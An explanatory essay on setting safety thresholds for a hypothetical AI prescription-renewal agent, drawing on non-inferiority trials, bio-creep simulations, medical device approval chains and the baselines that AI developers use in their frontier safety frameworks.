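The totals assume 10,000 renewals a year. The agent becomes safer than the clinicians in the third year but doesn't make up for its early errors until the seventh. Compared with unaided clinicians who stay at 10, it would be ahead from the first day. The case for moving early therefore depends on what people could achieve in the meantime and on whether the agent has to replace anyone to learn. If it could improve by drafting renewals for clinicians to check, the clinic would lose little by waiting.

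### Should machines set the standard for people?

Abbott (2018), in *The Reasonable Computer*, argues that computers, which have so far been held to a human standard, should eventually set the standard for people. When someone causes an accident, courts usually decide whether they were negligent by asking what a reasonable person would have done. Abbott proposes that courts should instead ask what a computer would have done, once computers are safer than people at the task and practical to use.

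Abbott's example is a driver traveling at 40 miles per hour when a child runs into the road 150 feet ahead. A reasonable person might not be able to stop in time. If an automated car of the same model would have stopped in about 100 feet, the driver would be liable. People could still drive, but they would have to pay for harm that a computer would have avoided.

Abbott answers the objection that this punishes people for doing their best by arguing that the law already does so. In *Vaughan v Menlove* (1837), an English court refused to apply a lower standard to a man of below-average intelligence, and modern courts generally do not excuse drivers for slow reflexes or poor eyesight. The victim's injuries are the same whoever was driving. Abbott makes exceptions where no computer was available, where one cost too much, or where the person had an overriding reason not to use one, such as a law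 requiring a human operator.

A less radical rule would keep the reasonable person as the standard but expect that person to use the computer when it is safer. Abbott objects that this could penalize good decisions. Suppose a self-driving car is ten times safer than a person in general but only half as safe on ice. A driver who skids on black ice might be liable for not using the car's software, even though the software would have been more dangerous there. If the rule took the ice into account, the driver would have to know about the ice in advance. This objection is weaker for the prescription tool, because a clinician can use it on every renewal and still make the decision.

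Abbott's proposal also works better for braking than for judgment. Engineers can measure a stopping distance, but a language model may give different answers to the same request. A court might learn only that the agent would have noticed the patient's failing kidneys seven times out of ten.

The proposal still requires someone to decide which people the computer must be safer than. If a court treated the prescription agent as the standard for all clinicians, an AI-assisted clinician could be liable for an error the agent would have avoided, even if the clinician was safer overall.

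Abbott expects courts eventually to compare computers with other computers. The stopping distance of one company's self-driving car, for example, would help set the standard for another's. Human performance would matter only during the transition. French law already does something similar when it requires one automated transport system to match another.

### How much safer does the public want machines to be?

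Surveys suggest that many people would reject a machine that was only as safe as a person. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, surveyed 499 people in China. They asked some about the risks of self-driving cars and others about ordinary ones, varying the stated rate of harm. They compared the levels of risk that the same share of each group would accept. Self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as ordinary ones to be tolerable.

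Liu, Wang and Vincent's *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers* compared 549 people in South Korea with the same Chinese respondents. The average ratio was 5.5 in South Korea and 4.7 in China for deaths, 4.0 and 2.4 for injuries, and 3.5 in both countries for property damage. Only the South Korean results add support for the earlier finding, because the Chinese respondents were not a new sample.

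These answers are a weak basis for a legal limit. Half of the South Koreans said they would accept the risk of death from ordinary cars only if it were at most about an eighth of the actual risk, yet people there use the roads every day. In another experiment, 292 Chinese students imagined either a human-driven taxi or a self-driving one, each as safe as the average driver. They were less willing to accept the risk of the self-driving taxi, and lower trust in it explained the difference. Better evidence of safety might therefore reduce the demand for extra safety.

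Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, found that people wanted a self-driving car to be safer than a human driver. The safer they believed their own driving to be, the more safety they required. Since people tend to overrate their own driving, many may still think a car that is safer than the average driver is less safe than they are.

More recent British research found moderate support for a lower bar. The UK Government reported that participants in six workshops for the Department for Transport were more willing to accept the "careful and competent" standard once they understood that it was higher than the average. Many found the phrase ambiguous and described good driving in terms of behavior more often than statistics. A separate report by DG Cities found that setting a standard above "careful and competent" could significantly increase public support.

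Attitudes to cars may not carry over to prescriptions. But if patients did want the agent to be four to five times as safe as unaided clinicians, it could make no more than 2 to 2.5 serious errors per 10,000 renewals. Neither the agent nor the AI-assisted clinicians, who make 4, would meet that limit. Enforcing it only on the agent would leave patients with clinicians who also exceed it.

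## How do medical regulators decide how much worse is acceptable?

With a margin of zero, an agent fails if it makes even one more serious error per million renewals than its comparator. That may be too strict for an agent with other advantages, such as answering requests at night. But any positive margin permits some extra harm, so whoever writes the rule has to justify the size of the margin.

Medical regulators have long dealt with this problem, because a new drug that works slightly less well than an existing one can still be worth having if it has fewer side effects or is easier to take.

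### How a non-inferiority trial works

The simplest way to test a drug is to compare it with a placebo. That is usually unethical if an existing treatment prevents death or irreversible harm, because some patients would have to go without it. Researchers can instead compare the new drug with the existing one and try to show that it is not much worse. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how to run such a non-inferiority trial in *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016):

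1. Before the trial, the researchers choose the non-inferiority margin.
2. They adopt the null hypothesis that the new treatment is worse than the comparator by at least the margin.
3. They run the trial and calculate a 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two treatments.
4. If the whole interval lies on the acceptable side of the margin, they reject the null hypothesis and call the new treatment non-inferior. Otherwise, they have not shown that it is good enough.

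For the prescription agent, the null hypothesis is:

agent's harm rate − comparator's harm rate ≥ margin

The agent passes if the upper end of the confidence interval for this difference is below the margin. An agent worse by exactly the margin would pass by chance about 2.5% of the time.

Schumi and Wittes explain in *Through the looking glass* (2011) that non-inferiority trials reverse the usual null hypothesis, which is that two treatments are the same. If a small standard trial finds no significant difference between an agent and clinicians, the developer might present that as proof that they are equally safe. In a non-inferiority trial, having too little data makes the agent less likely to pass.

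The table shows some possible results for agents compared with AI-assisted clinicians, with a margin of 3 serious errors per 10,000 renewals:

| Agent's extra serious errors per 10,000 | 95% confidence interval | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3.5 to 3.5 | Fail |
| 0 | −1 to 1 | Pass |
| 2 | 0.5 to 3.5 | Fail |
| 2 | 1.1 to 2.9 | Pass |
| −1.5 | −2.5 to −0.5 | Pass |

In their trials, three of these agents made no more errors than the clinicians, but one of the three fails because its trial was too small. The agent with an interval of 1.1 to 2.9 passes even though its trial shows it is worse than the clinicians. A trial would need hundreds of thousands of renewals in each group to produce an interval that narrow.

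The term "non-inferior" is therefore misleading. The FDA warns that a drug can pass a non-inferiority test without being as effective as its comparator, or even nearly as effective.

### Where the margin comes from

The FDA derives the margin from two quantities. M1 is the whole effect of the existing treatment compared with a placebo. M2 is the largest part of that effect that the new treatment may lose. Researchers cannot measure M1 in the new trial because nobody in it receives a placebo. They estimate it from earlier trials, assuming that the existing treatment performs now as it did then (the constancy assumption).

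The FDA illustrates the method with reteplase, a drug that dissolves blood clots after a heart attack. Reteplase was compared with an older drug, streptokinase. In earlier trials, streptokinase had reduced the death rate by 2.6 percentage points compared with a placebo, and the lower end of the 95% confidence interval was 2.1 points. The FDA cautiously used 2.1 points as M1. It then decided that a new drug should lose no more than half of this benefit, so it set M2 at 1.05 points.

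The reteplase trial therefore had to rule out a death rate 1.05 percentage points higher than with streptokinase, which would mean 105 extra deaths per 10,000 patients. It did, and the FDA approved reteplase.

The FDA enforces M1 more strictly than M2. If a trial cannot rule out a loss as large as M1, the new drug may not work at all. M2 is a judgment about how much loss of benefit is acceptable, so the FDA may accept a near miss, such as evidence that a drug preserves 48% of the effect when the requirement was 50%.

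In trials of drugs for heart disease, where effects may be small, regulators usually require a new drug to preserve at least half of the existing drug's effect. Requiring more would often make the trials impractically large. For antibiotics, whose effects are much larger, the usual margin is 10 to 15 percentage points. Regulators sometimes set a margin without any placebo-controlled trials. In old studies of pneumonia, 31% to 82% of untreated patients died, compared with 5% to 17% of those who received antibacterial drugs. The FDA considers this difference large enough to justify a margin of about 10 percentage points for deaths.

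### Does the method apply to safety?

The FDA's guidance on non-inferiority trials covers effectiveness and explicitly excludes safety, although the FDA has set safety margins for diabetes drugs elsewhere. Its reasoning can still limit how much of the benefit of the clinicians' AI tool an agent may give up, because that benefit is fewer serious errors, just as effectiveness in the reteplase trial meant fewer deaths. The reasoning is less helpful for harms that clinicians hardly ever cause, such as sending thousands of patients the same wrong dose overnight.

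The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) does let developers use a non-inferiority comparison to show that a treatment doesn't increase the risk of a side effect by an unacceptable amount. The margin must be based on a clinical argument about how large an increase is acceptable. When comparing risks, the agency usually wants the comparator to be the best available treatment. By that reasoning, the prescription agent's comparator would be clinicians using the AI tool.

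The consultation on the draft ended on May 31, 2026. In August, the agency's web page, *Draft guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), still listed the document as a draft.

The two regulators disagree about whether a treatment's other advantages can justify a wider margin. The FDA may allow a wider margin if, for example, the treatment has fewer serious side effects. The European Medicines Agency would not let a developer widen the margin because of an expected advantage. The developer would have to demonstrate the advantage in the trial, and the agency would then weigh it against any loss of effectiveness. The European rule seems better for AI agents, because developers could otherwise get a weaker safety standard by promising savings of time or money.

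### Setting the bar for the prescription agent

To apply the method to the prescription agent, we can treat the clinicians' AI tool as the existing treatment and working without AI as the placebo. Clinicians make 10 serious errors per 10,000 renewals without the tool and 4 with it, so M1, the number of errors the tool prevents, is 6. If the agent must preserve half of that benefit, M2 is 3, and the threshold is 4 + 3 = 7 serious errors per 10,000 renewals.

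More generally, if *f* is the fraction of the benefit that the agent must preserve:

bar = 4 + 6(1 − *f*)

| Fraction of the tool's benefit preserved | Highest acceptable rate per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| Half | 7 |
| Two-thirds | 6 |
| All | 4 |

The threshold depends on how much of the benefit of AI assistance the agent must preserve. It is the unaided baseline if the agent need not preserve any of the benefit, the AI-assisted baseline if it must preserve all of it, and between the two if it must preserve a fraction.

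The agent's true rate of 6 errors is below the bar of 7, but it could still fail a trial because the whole confidence interval for its extra errors has to be below 3.

The example so far assumes the clinic knows exactly how much the tool helps. Suppose studies estimate the benefit at 6 errors per 10,000, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 8. Under the FDA's approach, the clinic would use 4, the low end of the interval, as M1. Half of that is 2, so the bar falls from 7 to 6. The agent's true rate is now exactly at the bar, so it has only about a 2.5% chance of passing a trial.

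Poor evidence about the clinicians therefore makes the standard stricter for the agent. This gives the agent's developer a reason to pay for better studies of AI assistance, even though those studies may show that its competitors' tools work well.

If the evidence were even weaker, the clinic could not set a margin this way. The FDA gives the example of aspirin after a heart attack. In five of six placebo-controlled trials, fewer patients died with aspirin than with placebo, but in the largest trial slightly more did. When the FDA combined the trials, it could not rule out that aspirin had no effect on deaths, so aspirin could not serve as the comparator in a non-inferiority trial that measured deaths.

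The evidence on language models in diagnosis has been similarly mixed. In Goh and colleagues' first trial, GPT-4 did not clearly improve physicians' scores. If that trial were the only evidence about a tool, the tool would have no established benefit for an agent to preserve. The developer could still try to show that the agent is safer than clinicians using the tool, which doesn't require an estimate of M1.

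### Two ways to handle the uncertainty

The calculation above uses the fixed-margin method, which is conservative because it takes the pessimistic ends of two confidence intervals, one for the tool's benefit and one for the agent's extra errors. The synthesis method combines both uncertainties in a single calculation.

Let *B* be the estimated benefit of the tool and *D* the agent's estimated extra errors compared with AI-assisted clinicians, both per 10,000 renewals. Their standard errors, which measure the uncertainty of the estimates, are *s*<sub>B</sub> and *s*<sub>D</sub>. An agent that must preserve half of the benefit passes if:

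- Fixed margin: *D* + 1.96*s*<sub>D</sub> < ½(*B* − 1.96*s*<sub>B</sub>)
- Synthesis: *D* + 1.96√(*s*<sub>D</sub>² + ¼*s*<sub>B</sub>²) < ½*B*

Suppose the developer improves the agent, and in a new trial it makes 1 more error than the clinicians, with a standard error of 0.6. The tool's estimated benefit is still 6, with a standard error of 1.02 and an interval of 4 to 8. The agent fails under the fixed-margin method, because the left side is about 2.2 and the right side is 2. It passes under the synthesis method, because the left side is about 2.5 and the right side is 3.

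The agent and the data are the same in both calculations. The FDA recommends the fixed-margin method for M1, partly because the extra caution allows for small changes in the comparator's effect since the earlier trials, but it accepts the synthesis method for M2. The European Medicines Agency is stricter. It says a clinical argument for a margin works only with a fixed margin, because the synthesis method specifies a fraction of the comparator's effect to preserve, not a definite amount of harm. For the prescription agent, a fixed margin also lets everyone know the number before the trial starts.

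Often the choice makes no difference. The FDA applied both methods to a trial comparing ximelagatran, a drug to prevent strokes, with warfarin, and ximelagatran failed by both. To show that ximelagatran preserved half of warfarin's benefit, the trial had to rule out a rate of strokes and other dangerous clots about 38% higher than with warfarin. The estimated rate was 39% higher, and the confidence interval extended to 112% higher.

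### A margin for replacing a radiologist

ScreenTrustCAD, a trial at a Stockholm hospital, based its margin on differences among doctors. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram there, and the researchers wanted to know whether AI could replace one of them. In the trial, two radiologists and an AI system independently read the mammograms of 55,581 women (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023, *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*). If any of the three saw something suspicious, two radiologists discussed the images and decided whether to call the woman back. The researchers could then compare how many cancers different combinations of readers would have found.

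The margin was 15% fewer cancers found. An earlier study had shown that the least sensitive quarter of radiologists were 15% less sensitive than the most sensitive quarter. The choice makes some sense, because women already face a difference of that size depending on who reads their mammograms.

But this method allows an agent more errors when clinicians' error rates vary more, even if a few dangerous clinicians cause the variation. Suppose again that nine in ten clinicians without AI make 5 serious errors per 10,000 renewals and the rest make 55. The worst quarter would average 25 errors and the best quarter 5, a gap of 20. If a regulator added that gap to the overall average of 10, an agent could make 30 errors and still be acceptable.

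In ScreenTrustCAD, the wide margin turned out not to matter much:

| Readers | Cancers found | Ratio to two radiologists (95% confidence interval) | Women called back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 250 | — | 1,629 |
| One radiologist and AI | 261 | 1.04 (1.00 to 1.09) | 1,556 |
| AI alone | 246 | 0.98 (0.93 to 1.04) | 861 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 269 | 1.08 (1.04 to 1.11) | 1,716 |

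All three combinations with AI passed, and they would also have passed with a margin of 10%. With a margin of 5%, AI alone would have failed.

The result for AI alone is impressive, especially since it would have meant calling back 47% fewer women. But it doesn't show that AI could screen women by itself, because radiologists still discussed every mammogram that it flagged. Dembrower and colleagues also could not count the cancers that all three readers missed, because only women with suspicious mammograms had further tests.

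### When a trial can't detect a worse agent

A non-inferiority trial is useful only if it can detect a real difference between treatments, which regulators call assay sensitivity. In a trial without this ability, a bad treatment can look as good as the comparator.

One way to lose it is to test on easy tasks. Suppose that all serious errors occur in difficult renewals, which are 10% of a clinic's normal work, and that only 2% of the renewals in a trial are difficult. Consider a new agent that makes 15 serious errors per 10,000 in normal work, more than even unaided clinicians make:

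| | Errors per 10,000 in normal work | Errors per 10,000 in the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians without AI | 10 | 2 |
| AI-assisted clinicians | 4 | 0.8 |
| New agent | 15 | 3 |
| New agent's extra errors compared with AI-assisted clinicians | 11 | 2.2 |

With a margin of 3 errors per 10,000, this agent would pass a large enough trial. The margin assumes that the tool prevents 6 errors per 10,000, but it prevents only 1.2 on the trial's easier mix of renewals. An agent could therefore add more errors than the tool prevents and still pass.

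Expressing the margin as a ratio would catch this agent. The bar of 7 is 1.75 times the assisted clinicians' rate of 4, and in the trial the new agent's rate is 3.75 times theirs. The FDA prefers ratios for outcomes such as deaths and strokes, because a treatment's relative effect tends to vary less between groups of patients than its absolute effect. After reteplase, it switched to ratios for clot-dissolving drugs because death rates after heart attacks were falling. But a ratio would not help if the trial left out the kinds of renewals that the agent handles worst.

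Careless checking can also hide a difference. Suppose an agent makes 9 serious errors per 10,000 renewals and the assisted clinicians make 4. If the reviewers notice only half of the errors in each group, they will count 4.5 and 2. The measured difference will be 2.5, which is below the margin of 3, even though the real difference is 5.

Schumi and Wittes describe a more extreme failure, in which a mistake in assigning patients gives each group an even mixture of the two treatments. The groups then do equally well, however bad the new treatment is. Non-inferiority trials, they write, "tend to reward the careless". In a trial meant to show that a drug is better, the same mistake usually makes the drug fail.

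The most direct safeguard is to add a third group that receives a placebo. If the existing treatment clearly beats the placebo, the trial can detect a difference. The European Medicines Agency considers this the best design scientifically, but it is often unethical because some patients go without effective treatment. For the prescription agent, the third group would be clinicians without AI. That would be easier to justify in clinics that have not yet bought the tool, since their patients would receive their usual care. The clinic could also add some renewals with known errors to the reviewers' work and measure how many they catch.

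### Is preserving half of the benefit arbitrary?

The European Federation of Statisticians in the Pharmaceutical Industry (EFSPI) objected to M2 in its *Comments on Draft FDA "Guidance for Industry"*, which responded to a 2010 draft. It argued that a non-inferiority trial is meant to show that a drug works, so ruling out a loss of M1 should be enough. A drug tested against a placebo only has to beat the placebo, and requiring another drug to preserve half of a competitor's effect just because its trial had a different design sets an arbitrarily higher standard. EFSPI also argued that the fraction is subjective, and that companies that consult different experts will choose different ones.

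Even "half" of the tool's benefit can be calculated in two ways. On the ordinary scale, it gives a bar of 7 errors. But when the FDA halved warfarin's effect, it halved the logarithm of the ratio between the two rates, which is the same as taking the ratio's square root. Clinicians make 4 errors with the tool and 2.5 times as many without it, so this method gives a bar of √2.5 × 4, or about 6.3. An agent that made 6.5 errors would meet the first bar but miss the second.

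The FDA kept M2 in its final guidance. Its main reply is that researchers use these trials when it would be unethical to deny patients an effective treatment, and for the same reason it would usually be unacceptable for a new drug to lose most of that treatment's effect. EFSPI partly anticipated this reply. It accepted that a new drug might have to preserve some of the effect if an effective treatment already exists, but said that this requirement should then apply to any trial design.

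The FDA's reply is stronger for AI agents than for drugs. Under EFSPI's rule, the bar for the prescription agent would be 10, so an agent that replaced AI-assisted clinicians could cancel the tool's entire benefit and still meet it. Doctors can keep prescribing an old drug when a weaker one comes onto the market, but a patient whose clinic has replaced its clinicians with an agent may not be able to choose a clinician instead.

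That is a good argument for preserving some of the benefit, but not for preserving exactly half. The European Medicines Agency says that a fraction is not a clinical justification unless someone considers what the loss would mean for patients. If the tool had cut errors from 100 to 4 per 10,000, preserving half of the benefit would allow an agent to make 52, which is 13 times as many as the clinicians it replaced. The agency also rejects choosing a margin just because a trial of practical size could test it. If testing a justified margin would take an impractically large trial, it says, researchers should admit that they cannot demonstrate what they wanted to.

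For the group of clinics that handles a million renewals a year, a margin of 3 per 10,000 means accepting up to 300 additional serious errors a year compared with AI-assisted clinicians. Whoever sets the threshold at 7 should be able to explain what patients get in return.

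## Can every new system pass while total risk grows?

Suppose the clinic sets the limit at 7 serious errors per 10,000 renewals, 3 more than its AI-assisted clinicians make. An agent with 7 errors meets the limit and replaces the clinicians. A year later, another developer offers a cheaper agent. If the clinic compares it with the agent already in use and allows the same margin of 3, the cheaper agent can make 10 errors and still pass. The agent after that can make 13, which is more than clinicians made before they had any AI.

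Safety can decline gradually through a series of approvals that each allow a small loss, which statisticians call creep. In the group of clinics that handles a million renewals a year, three approvals could add 900 serious errors a year, although each allowed an increase of no more than 300.

### What stops a chain of approvals from going too far?

The error rate can rise without limit only if the margin stays the same size. A regulator could instead recalculate the margin for each new agent, requiring it to preserve half of its predecessor's remaining advantage over unaided clinicians, who make 10 errors.

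| | Highest rate with a margin of 3 | Highest rate if each agent preserves half of the remaining benefit |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted clinicians | 4 | 4 |
| After one approval | 7 | 7 |
| After two approvals | 10 | 8.5 |
| After three approvals | 13 | 9.25 |

With the recalculated margin, the error rate approaches 10 per 10,000 but never reaches it. Patients still lose most of the benefit, because the last agent in the table prevents only 0.75 errors per 10,000, while the clinicians' AI tool prevented 6.

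Even this protection depends on the constancy assumption, which here means that the AI tool still prevents 6 errors per 10,000, as it did when the clinic set the margin. Suppose pharmacies begin to block many dangerous renewals themselves, so that clinicians' errors fall to 5 without AI and 3 with it. The tool now prevents only 2 errors, but a clinic that kept the old margin of 3 could, in a single approval, accept an agent that made 6, which is more than clinicians make without AI.

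The assumption can also fail in a way that makes the test stricter. If the tool improves so that AI-assisted clinicians make 2.8 errors, it prevents 7.2. With a margin of 3, an agent must then preserve at least 58% of that benefit instead of half.

### How likely is creep?

The sequence 4, 7, 10, 13 is the largest increase the rule allows, and it would rarely happen. An agent that is worse by the whole margin has a 2.5% chance of passing, so the chance that three in a row would pass at the first attempt is about 1 in 64,000.

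An agent that is only slightly worse than the last is more likely to pass. If each new agent makes 1 more error per 10,000 than the one before, and the trials are large enough to give a standard error of 0.6, each agent has about a 92% chance of passing. After seven such agents, the rate would be 11 errors per 10,000, and the chance that all seven would pass is about 54%. Seven generations of a drug might take decades, but a software company can release several versions of an agent in a year.

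*Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (Everson-Stewart and Emerson, 2010) simulated chains of drug trials to find out when creep occurs. Each chain began with a trial of an effective drug against a placebo. Patients on the placebo had bad outcomes, such as death, at 1.5 times the rate of those on the drug. Ten more trials followed, each comparing a new drug with the current standard drug. To win approval, the new drug had to preserve half of the standard drug's benefit. An approved drug became the new standard if its estimated benefit was larger than the current standard's.

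They ran 1,000 chains for each set of assumptions. They called a drug ineffective if the rate of bad outcomes on a placebo would be at most 1.1 times the rate on the drug, and harmful if patients would do better on the placebo. The table gives the worst result under each assumption about how the drugs' effects changed.

| Assumption | Chains that approved an ineffective drug | Chains that approved a harmful drug |
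|---|---|---|
| Each drug's effect stays constant | 6.0% | 1.0% |
| The share of patients whom the drugs can help varies at random | 13.3% | 3.1% |
| That share falls steadily | 16.3% | 4.9% |
| The share falls, and the quality of new drugs follows that of the current standard | 23.3% | 18.8% |
| The same, and researchers ignore the uncertainty about the standard drug's benefit | 44.0% | 35.9% |

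When effects stayed constant, creep was rare in most settings. The 6% figure comes from small trials of new drugs that were, on average, much weaker than the original. When new drugs were as good on average as the original, an ineffective drug was approved in at most 0.6% of chains.

One reason is that the test was hard to pass. The smallest trials stopped after 100 bad outcomes, which left so much uncertainty that a new drug had to look considerably better than its comparator to show that it was not much worse. If the placebo trial had estimated the original drug's benefit correctly, the new drug could pass only if patients on the original drug had bad outcomes at a rate about 27% higher than patients on the new one. Even in trials with 500 bad outcomes, the new drug had to look about as good as its comparator.

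The simulated developers also drew most of their new drugs from a range that did not depend on the current standard. If a weak drug became the standard, a later one was likely to be better, so the standard's effect tended to rise and fall instead of only declining.

Creep became more common when constancy failed, because each drug's estimated benefit depended on every earlier comparison back to the placebo trial. In one version of the simulation, 95% of patients could benefit from the drugs in the first trial but only 45% could in the last. A good drug and a bad drug look similar in patients whom neither can help, so the later trials showed smaller differences between drugs. But the margin was still based on the larger benefit in the original trial. Similarly, testing prescription agents mostly on easy renewals would make good and bad agents look more alike, and a margin based on harder cases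 would be too lenient.

Larger trials didn't solve this. Even with 500 bad outcomes per trial, up to 10.2% of chains approved an ineffective drug when the share of patients who could benefit fell steadily. A larger trial measures the difference between two drugs more precisely, but it doesn't show whether the comparator still works as well as it did.

In the detailed results for one setting, the chains that went wrong started, on average, with a higher estimate of the original drug's benefit than the others did. The ineffective drugs usually appeared late, at a median of the ninth trial out of eleven. For the prescription agent, the corresponding estimate is that the AI tool prevents 6 errors. A mistake in that estimate could go unnoticed for several approvals and then let a bad agent pass.

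A developer might also try to cheat by choosing a weak comparator. Everson-Stewart and Emerson tested this by always choosing the approved drug that would give a useless new drug its best chance. This choice made hardly any difference while effects stayed constant. The estimated benefit of a drug that has come through several trials tends to be exaggerated, which makes the next test easier to pass, but it is also more uncertain, which makes the test harder.

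The simulations suggest that AI agents could be vulnerable to creep for two reasons. Clinicians' performance changes as they adopt better tools, so constancy is unlikely to hold for long. Developers also often build new versions from old ones, which resembles the simulations where new drugs followed the current standard. In one such case, where new drugs were slightly worse on average than the standard and didn't vary much, the share of chains that approved an ineffective drug rose from zero to 23%.

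But when new drugs varied widely in quality, comparing them with the current standard made creep less common, because large improvements raised the standard for later drugs. If AI developers keep making their agents much safer, the clinic's error rate may never creep upward. The danger is greater when a developer replaces an agent with a cheaper or faster version that is almost as safe.

### Medical devices approved by comparison

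For decades, section 510(k) of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has let companies sell many kinds of medical device if they show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, called the predicate. The predicate may have reached the market in the same way, so a chain of comparisons can lead back to a device that was on sale before 1976, when Congress gave the FDA broad powers to review devices before sale.

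The 510(k) route has no general numerical margin. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate, and if its technology differs, the manufacturer must show that it is as safe and effective. Most applications contain no clinical data. The US Supreme Court observed in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) that the process focuses on equivalence, not safety.

A chain can continue even after one of its predicates proves unsafe. In 1999, Boston Scientific recalled the ProteGen sling, a mesh implant for urinary incontinence, because of complications. By then the FDA had cleared another mesh sling by comparing it with the ProteGen. The recall did not undo that clearance, and the later sling could serve as a predicate for others.

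Comparison can also miss a new danger. DePuy's ASR XL hip replacement, a metal ball in a metal cup, reached the US market in 2005 on the basis of a comparison with earlier implants, without a clinical trial. DePuy recalled it in 2010, after British data showed that about one in eight patients needed another operation within five years.

These cases don't show how often safety declines along a chain, because people mostly investigate a device's ancestry after it fails. The ASR XL was also a sudden failure rather than a gradual loss of safety. The Institute of Medicine, which reviewed the 510(k) process for the FDA, concluded in 2011 that clearance does not establish that a device is safe and effective, and recommended replacing the process. But its committee did not believe that unsafe devices had caused a public-health crisis.

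A 510(k)-style test would be riskier for AI agents than for medical devices. Engineers can compare the materials and dimensions of two hip implants, but two agents with the same job and nearly the same design may behave differently after retraining. Requiring the comparator to have a good record in real use, as the French rule for automated road transport does, would offer some protection.

### Pre-AI and post-AI baselines

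Many developers of advanced AI models publish safety frameworks that describe the dangerous capabilities they test for and the safeguards they plan to use. These frameworks mostly cover catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. Developers often ask how much a new model would add to what such a person could already do.

The answer depends on which tools the people in the comparison already have. In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen (2025) describe two baselines. A pre-AI baseline assumes that people have no modern AI systems, only older technology such as that of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available.

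Some invented figures show how much the choice matters. With pre-AI tools, 1 in every 10,000 people who try to make a biological weapon succeeds. Developers then release three models, each more capable than the last, under a rule that each new model may add at most 3 successes per 10,000 people.

| Best tools available | Successes per 10,000 attempts | Increase over the pre-AI baseline | Increase over the post-AI baseline |
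|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-AI tools | 1 | — | — |
| Model A | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Model B | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Model C | 7 | 6 | 2 |

All three models pass against the post-AI baseline, but only Model A passes against the pre-AI one. Alaga and Chen describe this danger, in which each model seems to add little risk while the total becomes unacceptable. They also found that developers did not consistently specify which baseline they used. A developer could truthfully describe Model C as adding either 2 successes or 6, depending on the baseline.

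*Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (Frontier Model Forum, 2025) describes a similar choice between static and marginal standards. A static standard always measures risk against the same date, while a marginal standard measures what a model adds to the risk that already exists. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

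The Forum sees problems with both static and marginal standards. A static standard is clear and consistent, but it could hold back a careful developer while others go ahead with weaker safeguards. It also doesn't account for changes in the threat that are unrelated to AI. A marginal standard adapts to such changes but allows what the Forum calls "risk creep", in which small increases in risk accumulate. It also lets one irresponsible developer change the baseline for everyone by releasing a dangerous model.

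### Why better AI can make one test harder and another easier

As AI improves, clinicians who use it make fewer errors, so a prescription agent has to be safer to match them. The baseline for misuse moves in the opposite direction, because attackers who use AI can cause more harm, so a new model adds less to what they can already do.

| | Prescription agent | Model that could help make a weapon |
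|---|---|---|
| What the baseline measures | Errors by clinicians | Harm that attackers can already cause |
| Effect of better AI on the baseline | Falls | Rises |
| Effect of regularly updating the baseline | The test gets harder | The test gets easier |
| Effect of keeping an old baseline | The test stays easier | The test stays harder |

It is therefore unsafe to recommend an up-to-date baseline in every case. Such a baseline would keep the prescription agent from passing merely by being better than clinicians were in 2021. But it would also let a developer release a model much more dangerous than anything available in 2021 if another company had already released one nearly as dangerous.

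One agent may need both kinds of test. The prescription agent can make mistakes on its own, and patients can try to trick it into renewing addictive drugs. The clinic can test for mistakes by comparing the agent with clinicians who use current tools. Comparing it with other clinics' agents would be a poor test of whether it resists trickery if patients could already fool those agents easily.

### Which baselines do AI developers use?

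At least six of the thirteen organizations with published safety frameworks had referred to risk relative to competitors' models by October 2025, though some of the references were only implicit. This count comes from *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

| Developer and framework date | Comparison that could affect its decisions |
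|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Models from developers that crossed a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Highly capable models from developers without comparable safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Publicly available models with similar capabilities and weaker security |
| Meta, February 2025 | What would happen without this particular model |
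| Microsoft, February 2025 | Available tools and information, including models that anyone can download |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Other public research and existing tools |

Meta's framework treats a model as reaching the critical threshold only if a particular catastrophe would not occur without it. Under this test, almost any model with a close substitute could fall below the threshold. If two companies each have a model that could help a terrorist make the same weapon, neither model is strictly necessary, so neither may count as critical. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies this definition in practice.

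OpenAI and Anthropic have used a fixed date as the baseline for deciding whether a model was dangerous. But they have allowed themselves to consider competitors when deciding how strong its safeguards should be.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) has three risk tiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. A model belongs in the second tier if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Because this baseline is fixed, the test does not get easier to pass as other companies' models improve.

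The lowest tier has no such date. It covers models that offer minimal advantage over "publicly available information or search engines", and models that give experts only minor help. The lowest tier for cyberattacks also refers to publicly available resources. Search engines now include AI, so these tiers could cover increasingly capable models unless OpenAI takes the phrases to mean what was available on a fixed date.

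Under the same framework, OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the safety reports on its most capable models. It does not consider an update necessary if a model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Such a comparison is less likely to lead to creep if the reference model has had a full assessment than if it, too, passed only by comparison with another model.

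According to the Frontier Model Forum, Anthropic used 2023 as a fixed baseline when it first assessed a model's risk, before considering safeguards. But its policy allowed it to reconsider the safeguards if another developer crossed a capability threshold without equivalent ones.

### How the clauses on competitors have changed

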